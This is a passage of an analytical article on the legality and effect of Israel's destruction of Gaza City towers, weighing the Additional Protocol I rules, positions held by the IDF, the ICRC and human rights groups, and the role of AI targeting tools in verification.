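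Because the buildings were unnamed, news outlets have linked what is evidently the same IDF statement to different ones. Long War Journal links the statement, which described observation posts inside a tower and explosives planted nearby, to al-Soussi. Ynet's *IDF demolishes Gaza City towers Hamas used to power tunnels* links it to al-Rawiya. The military said that solar panels on al-Rawiya's roof "may have been connected" to a tunnel, a much more cautious claim than Ynet's headline.

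Still, the military argument was stronger in 2025 than it had been in 2021. Ground troops were about to enter the city, and somebody with a camera on an upper floor could follow their movements, possibly without residents noticing. Amnesty accepts that towers can have strategic value in urban fighting, but argues that possible future use can't justify destroying them. The Italian Tower, a 17-storey complex, was empty and locked when Israel destroyed it on 26 September, so at least in that case the army was not removing a lookout hidden among residents.

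Katz's posts are the main evidence of another purpose. On 8 September he wrote that "the roofs of the terror towers will tremble", called this a final warning, and told Hamas to release the hostages and disarm or see Gaza destroyed. A week later Israel bombed the al-Ghafri tower, the tallest in the city. L'Orient Today's *After destroying Gaza's tallest tower, Israel expands its invasion into the city* reports that the 20-storey building housed hundreds of families as well as media offices and local businesses. Katz celebrated its collapse as "drowning the hotbeds of terrorism and incitement". He had used similar words the day before about the Islamic University, which the IDF had described in 2023 as a place for making weapons and for training.

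Katz was the minister responsible for the army, and his public posts tied the destruction of the city to a demand while the campaign was under way. Nothing comparable is on record for the first week of the war. The posts do not document how the army chose its targets, and Katz may have written them to appeal to Israeli voters. They also do not fully support the claim about civilian pressure, because Katz threatened Hamas with the loss of the city but did not say that its residents should force Hamas to give in.

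Ynet's *Operation Gideon's Chariots II has begun* reports that Israeli defence officials hoped bringing the towers down in daylight would encourage some of the estimated one million displaced people sheltering nearby to flee south. This would get people out of the army's way even if nobody in Gaza put pressure on Hamas. The officials also said that Hamas still had advanced surveillance technology, so they may have seen the strikes as a way both to move civilians and to weaken Hamas's surveillance.

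Amnesty's study, the IDF's statement of 10 September and Long War Journal do not call these buildings power targets or mention the Gospel. The campaign closely resembles what Abraham's sources described: tall buildings, a phone call, a claimed Hamas presence and total collapse. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the army treated these buildings as power targets too. But it could also have picked the towers for the view from their upper floors, and it would not have needed an AI system to find the tallest buildings in the city.

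### Did the bombing move Hamas?

Abraham's sources disagreed about whether destroying high-rises hurt Hamas. One described a belief within the army that it "really hurts Hamas" because it frightens the population and causes a public reaction. The security source who called the 2021 strikes a failure had followed Hamas closely and told +972 Magazine of hearing "firsthand how much they did not care" about the civilians and the lost buildings. If Hamas was indifferent to the residents' losses, frightening the residents would achieve little.

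In October 2023, Hamas responded to the bombing by threatening to kill hostages if Israel hit civilian targets without advance warning, Al-Monitor reported. It also claimed that Israeli strikes had already killed four captives. Two weeks into the war, the Israeli commentator Avi Issacharoff wrote that Hamas's military arm did not appear to have suffered significant harm. *Iron Swords* (Férey and Néron-Bancel, 2025), a French military study of the war's first year, credits the IDF with tactical agility but counts its failure to understand Hamas among its main weaknesses.

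Senior Israelis have defended military pressure in general. Before Israel resumed the war in March 2025, the IDF's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, told Katz that there must not be "even one minute of negotiations without effective military pressure", according to Haredim 10's *80 targets in 10 minutes*. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has opened 'gates of hell' on hostages with return to war* reports that Yoav Gallant, defence minister in 2023, also said Hamas would make a reasonable deal only under heavy military pressure. The headline quotes a former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, who thought the renewed fighting endangered the hostages. Neither Zamir nor Gallant was talking about towers, and someone could believe that Hamas responds to losing fighters and territory but not to civilians losing their flats.

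Nobody can separate the effect of bombing towers from the effect of other events at the time. The fighting stopped within days of the tower strikes in 2014, and about a month after the first tower fell in 2025, which could suggest that the strikes worked. But Israel bombed the 2014 towers at the end of a seven-week war, when both sides may have been ready to stop anyway. In 2025 its troops were also moving into Gaza City, and US President Donald Trump was urging Netanyahu to move quickly. None of Abraham's sources describes a case in which people who had lost their homes got Hamas to change course.

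## Is it lawful to bring down such buildings?

Whether the bombing moved Hamas has no bearing on its legality. That depends on what was in each building, what the army expected its destruction to achieve and cost, and why it attacked. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions:

- Military objective (article 52): an army may attack an object only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" here means intended future use.
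- Doubt (article 52): an attacker who is unsure must presume that a home, a school or another normally civilian building is civilian.
- Terror (article 51): an attack is unlawful if its primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.
- Proportionality (articles 51 and 57): an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
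- Precautions (article 57): the attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

Israel never joined the protocol, but many of the protocol's rules are also customary law, which binds every state. In 2015 the IDF invited John Merriam, a US Army lawyer, and the legal scholar Michael Schmitt to interview members of its legal service, the Military Advocate General's Corps. Merriam reports in *Inside IDF Targeting* (Articles of War, 2023) that Israel accepts as customary law the definition of a military objective, the presumption in cases of doubt and the proportionality rule. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers the ban on terror attacks and the duty to take precautions customary law as well.

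Israel is a party to the Fourth Geneva Convention, which prohibits collective punishment and forbids an occupying power to destroy property unless military operations make this "absolutely necessary". Israel says it has not occupied Gaza since it withdrew its troops and settlers in 2005, so in its view the ban on destruction does not apply there. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found in 2024 that the withdrawal had not entirely released Israel from an occupier's duties. The ban on collective punishment depends less on whether Gaza is occupied, because the International Committee of the Red Cross treats that ban as customary law in every armed conflict.

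### One tower, step by step

Suppose an armed group rents two flats on the sixth floor of a 12-storey block of 48 flats. The army phones the residents, everybody leaves, and two hours later aircraft bring down the block.

A lawyer would start by asking what the group does in its two flats. Schmitt writes in *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021) that the mere presence of fighters doesn't make a building a military objective. They have to use the building itself, for example as a command post, a weapons store or a place to shoot from. Of the "half floor" uses Abraham's source mentioned, a spokesperson's office would normally fail this test, and a meeting place would pass only if operatives did something like directing operations there.

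Even if the flats hold a command post, the army has just told everyone to leave, and the group has probably taken its computers along. This happened at al-Jalaa, according to Just Security's *The IDF's Unlawful Attack on Al Jalaa Tower*, a legal analysis of the May 2021 strike. It argues that the warning had already put the offices out of action, that Hamas was unlikely to return to a building under threat, and that destroying the tower therefore offered no definite military advantage. Any equipment left behind might have been a lawful target, but leaving it there would not count as using the building.

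One objection is that this reasoning penalises an army for giving a warning. Hamas removed items from al-Jalaa after the IDF's warning, and the IDF said it was "willing to pay that price to not harm any ...". If an army also lost its right to bomb by giving a warning, it would have a reason not to warn next time. But the army could watch the building and strike if the group came back. It would also have a better case for striking at once if the group depended on equipment that couldn't be removed, such as a large fixed antenna.

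If the army is unsure whether the group will return, the presumption of civilian use matters. According to Just Security, some states require clear evidence of military use or intent to overcome it, while others require that such use or intent be more likely than not. The United States rejects the presumption in this form but accepts that an army may not attack on speculation. Merriam writes that the IDF applies a standard of reasonableness, given the information and time available. A 30% chance that the group would return would fail the "more likely than not" test, but it is less clear whether it would fail a reasonableness standard.

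Now make the case easier for the army and assume that the command post is still working when the bombs fall. Lawyers disagree about the other 46 flats. Schmitt describes two established views and proposes another:

| View | What is the military objective? | Do the other 46 flats count as civilian damage? |
|---|---|---|
| IDF and United States | The whole block | No |
| ICRC | The whole block | Yes |
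| Schmitt | The two flats, if the attacker can locate and hit them separately; otherwise the whole block | Yes if it can, no if it can't |

The ICRC worries that a minor military use of a building would otherwise mean that everyone else's home in it has no weight in the proportionality calculation. Just Security's analysis calls the IDF's view "grotesque" and points out an odd result: the IDF accepts that damage to furniture in the civilian flats counts as civilian damage, but would not count damage to the flats themselves.

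Schmitt shares the ICRC's worry but thinks its solution contradicts the protocol. The proportionality rule covers damage to civilian objects, which the protocol defines as everything that is not a military objective. If the whole block is a military objective, no part of it can also be a civilian object. Schmitt adds that the ICRC's view could encourage fighters to move into large buildings full of civilians, because the number of homes might then rule out an attack.

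Schmitt admits that no state is known to have adopted the alternative, and says that many armies follow the whole-building view or something close to it. Denmark follows that view in law but tells its forces to count the civilian part when it is of particular and direct importance to the people it serves. According to Just Security's analysis, however, most experts and a number of states side with the ICRC.

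This disagreement probably matters more for power targets than for any other class of target. Planners had already put the expected deaths at zero. If the 46 flats are also given no weight, the remaining civilian harm is little more than lost furniture and damage to neighbouring buildings, which a small military advantage could outweigh.

Damage to neighbouring buildings can be serious, and it counts under every legal view of whether an attack is lawful. When Hanadi tower fell in 2021, part of it landed on a ten-storey apartment block next door. The block's owner told Human Rights Watch that its 25 flats were no longer habitable and valued the building at about $1.3 million.

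The army must also consider using a smaller weapon. Schmitt suggests that a helicopter could hit an outside flat with a rocket or a gun, or that a low-blast munition could collapse the ceiling of a top floor. Neither would work if the army knew only that the group was somewhere in the building. The IDF's reason for destroying all of al-Jalaa, that Hamas occupied several floors, would not apply if the group used only two flats and the army knew which ones. Human Rights Watch points out that Israeli forces had previously shown they could hit single floors. The IDF, though, considers sparing the rest of a partly military building a matter of policy rather than law. Its lawyers told Schmitt that it tries to do so, and sometimes decides not to attack at all.

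### Can pressure on civilians count as an advantage?

Under both the definition of a military objective and the proportionality rule, the advantage from an attack must be military. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which is closer to the IDF than to its critics on partly used buildings, says that lowering civilian morale is not a definite military advantage, but that an otherwise lawful attack does not become unlawful because it also lowers morale. Human Rights Watch says that "power targets" are not an accepted concept in the laws of war and that each building must still pass the ordinary tests.

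A planner would therefore have to justify destroying the block without counting the effect on Gaza's residents as a military advantage. One of Abraham's sources thought the military value did not usually justify such destruction. If so, most of the strikes would be unlawful whatever their motive.

Motive can also make a strike unlawful, but only if spreading terror was the primary purpose. An air force that destroys a working command post does not break this rule by being pleased that the neighbours are frightened. The case is harder if the post was just an excuse. A defender could argue that the army hit a real military objective and that its private reasons don't matter, while a critic could answer that the treaty makes purpose decisive. The sources' accounts support both readings. One spoke of an effect that "scares the population", but others spoke of pressure, which need not involve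 terror. Moving people out first makes it unlikely that the army intended to kill them, but it could still have intended to frighten them.

### The IDF's defence

Israel's strongest argument is that Hamas fights from civilian buildings, and an army that could never attack them could hardly fight Hamas at all. Merriam writes that Hamas has few ordinary military installations and typically stores weapons, bases fighters and runs operations in flats, houses and schools. Merriam found the IDF's legal positions "well within the mainstream" and its lawyers exceptionally competent, but made no judgment about particular strikes. IDF lawyers review each planned target, and reservists join them when war breaks out.

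The IDF also points to its warnings. Its best evidence is the towers it bombed in 2021, which were empty because it gave up surprise to warn the occupants. By all accounts, those strikes killed nobody. In a first article, which Daily Alert summarised as *West Point Scholar Says IDF Strike on Gaza Building Housing Foreign Media*, Schmitt concluded that al-Jalaa was a lawful target if the Israeli account of its use was accurate. Brian Cox, a former US military lawyer, also defended the strike in Just Security. In his title, he conceded that the critics had the law right but said they had applied it wrongly.

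The Military Advocate General, the IDF's chief lawyer, has published decisions that show how the IDF applies the law to strikes on buildings in military use. The IDF's *MAG Corps Press Release (Update 5 August 2016)* (2016) describes an air strike on a house in al-Bureij, in central Gaza, that reportedly killed seven people in July 2014. The lawyers found that Hamas was running an active command centre there and that four of the dead were militants. They judged that the army had reasonably expected the civilian harm not to be excessive. They also found that the law required no warning, because the attack was meant to hit the people in the command centre as well as the centre itself, and a warning would have defeated that aim.

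The army gave at least an hour's notice before the tower strikes in 2021, so killing the people inside cannot have been the aim, and destroying portable equipment can hardly have been the main one. The military advantage must have come from destroying the building itself or something fixed to it. The army could have had a reason to do that, but the general claim that a tower contained "military assets" doesn't explain what it was.

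The IDF told +972 Magazine that Hamas systematically uses civilians as human shields. Some of Abraham's sources agreed, saying that Hamas deliberately endangers civilians and uses force to try to stop them from evacuating. Using human shields is a war crime, but it doesn't cancel the attacker's duties. Merriam explains that Israel, like many states, still counts people whom Hamas forces to stay near a target when it weighs civilian harm. It treats those who stay voluntarily to deter an attack as participants in the fighting, even if they don't physically block anything, which the ICRC disputes.

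From the air, the IDF may be unable to distinguish these groups from each other or from people too ill to leave. The shield argument matters most for the 2023 strikes on occupied buildings, because the only civilian harm from destroying an empty tower is the loss of property and its consequences.

### The findings against Israel

Human Rights Watch concluded that the four tower strikes it examined in 2021 apparently violated the laws of war and may amount to war crimes. It argued that the damage to civilian property looked disproportionate even if armed groups had been present. It also noted that any armed group that based itself in the towers had broken its duty to keep military activity away from civilians.

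One detail in its research weakens the IDF's account of al-Jawhara tower. The army said the building contained Hamas's West Bank headquarters, but six days after the strike it said it had attacked another building that served the same purpose. Hamas may have had two offices or may have moved, but if it could move in six days, destroying an 11-storey tower gained the army little.

Amnesty International concluded that Israel destroyed the four buildings at the end of the 2014 war deliberately and "without any military justification", as quoted by +972 Magazine. In its 2026 investigation, Amnesty calls on prosecutors to investigate the destruction of the 13 Gaza City buildings as wanton destruction, collective punishment and direct attacks on civilian objects. It cites Katz's posts as evidence that the aim was political pressure.

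Much of Amnesty's argument relies on the rule for occupiers, which allows destruction only when it is absolutely necessary. This is a much stricter test than a definite military advantage. Destroying a building with an observation post on its roof might offer such an advantage without being absolutely necessary, particularly if soldiers could deal with the post in some other way. Israel would also object that it could not be occupying a city that its troops were still trying to capture. The charge of direct attacks on civilian objects does not require occupation, but its outcome depends on whether the observation posts existed.

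Sixteen Israeli law scholars took a position between these in a September 2025 letter to Netanyahu, Katz and the heads of the army, published on Verfassungsblog as *Grave concerns regarding serious violations of international law* (2025). They wrote that a general fear that Hamas might one day use a building does not make it a military objective. But they accepted that an attack might be lawful if the army had clear information about enemy use, or a clear assessment that the building gave the enemy "a tangible tactical advantage" during the fighting. A tower overlooking advancing troops could qualify as a military objective on that basis, if the army had assessed that particular tower. The standard paragraph the IDF issued after most strikes doesn't show whether it had made such an assessment.

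The scholars also warned that people who stay after an evacuation order remain civilians, so the army must not assume that a building is empty just because it ordered everyone to leave. They called for the operation in Gaza City to stop.

### What does AI change?

The legal tests are the same whether a person or a program proposes the target, but using a program may change how well the army meets its duty to verify. For the invented block, somebody has to confirm which flats the group uses, what it does there and whether it is still there. A high score for links to Hamas would not be enough to confirm any of this, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. A press officer's phone and a rocket commander's phone could both connect a building to Hamas, but only the commander's activity is likely to make any part of it a lawful target.

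In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, Mimran and Dahan (2024) accept that producing targets rapidly, with little time for review, may fall short of the duty to do everything feasible to verify them. But they stress that the Gospel is used only at the intelligence stage, and that lawyers, operational advisers and more senior intelligence officers later examine its proposals and sometimes reject them. If those checks work as described, a three-minute first review is not necessarily unlawful.

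This answer depends on what the later reviewers know. A lawyer can decide whether a command post is a lawful target, but if a press office is mislabeled in the file as a command post, the lawyer's approval will not correct the mistake. Additional reviewers can catch it only if at least one of them has separate evidence.

Human Rights Watch argues that the tools rely on faulty data and that their results are impossible to check, and warns that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when other information contradicts it. It says Israel would be violating the laws of war if officers acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny and civilians were harmed. There is some evidence of bad data. The Washington Post reported that an internal audit found that some of the IDF's systems for processing Arabic misinterpreted important slang. Such an error could lead to an innocent conversation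 being treated as evidence that an address is linked to an armed group.

The IDF says analysts can see the information behind each suggested target. Mimran and Dahan doubt that this is enough under pressure, and want another authority to approve every target separately. They also consider the Gospel a new "means of warfare" that Israel should formally review for legality before use. Human Rights Watch says that such tools are not weapons, but that the laws of war govern their use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new means of warfare, but Israel is not a party, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty.

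Mimran, Pacholska and colleagues (2024) also criticize the press coverage. In *Beyond the Headlines*, published in Articles of War, they argue that commentary depicting a data-driven factory for mass assassination misunderstands both how armies work and what AI tools can realistically do. This is a fair objection to the idea that a program orders strikes, but it does less to answer the worry about hurried reviewers.

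Most of the power targets of October 2023 were probably already on file, so old intelligence may be a bigger legal problem for them than fast review. An office that an armed group rented in 2021 could have had a new tenant by 2023. The law applies to the situation at the time of the attack, so a careful review two years earlier would not be enough, whether or not AI was used.

Sebastian Ben Daniel, an Israeli academic and writer, raised a different objection in April 2026, that approving strikes one by one fails to account for their combined harm. If the army destroyed 100 blocks like the one in the example, it would destroy 4,600 civilian flats. An officer might judge the loss of 46 homes acceptable each time, without anyone having to decide whether the loss of 4,600 was acceptable. An AI system that supplies more targets makes this problem worse, though AI is not its cause.

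The proportionality rule is of limited help in judging the total harm because it applies to "an attack". Several states that joined the protocol declared that they judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. An army that does this should presumably add up the harm in the same way. The total can also be judged under the law of self-defence, which limits the overall force a state may use. An analysis in Lawfare of the war's first year accepts that Israel's stated aim was legitimate self-defence but concludes that the harm in Gaza was excessive. The Israeli scholars raised the same concern about the Gaza City operation. Neither argument would show that any particular tower was an unlawful target.

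### Investigations so far

After the 2014 war, the Military Advocate General received complaints about some 360 incidents. By August 2018 it had opened 31 criminal investigations, according to the IDF (2018). Two were still open. Only one had led to charges, and the three soldiers convicted had been involved in looting. The Military Advocate General had closed about 160 other cases after a factual examination, without a criminal investigation, because it saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

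Members of the same corps advise on targets before a strike, which makes it hard for the corps to judge impartially whether the strike was lawful. Complainants can appeal to Israel's attorney general. The International Commission of Jurists (2022), a lawyers' human rights organisation, notes that the UN human rights office has more than once found no significant steps towards accountability for alleged IDF war crimes in the Gaza wars from 2008 to 2021.

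In July 2021 the IDF told Human Rights Watch that it was looking into "various incidents" from that May. The UN Human Rights Council had already created a commission of inquiry, and Human Rights Watch urged it to examine unlawful attacks by both sides.

In November 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant, mainly over the use of starvation as a method of war. No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the destruction of a tower. Of the crimes Amnesty names, the court's statute lists wanton destruction and attacks on civilian objects but not collective punishment.
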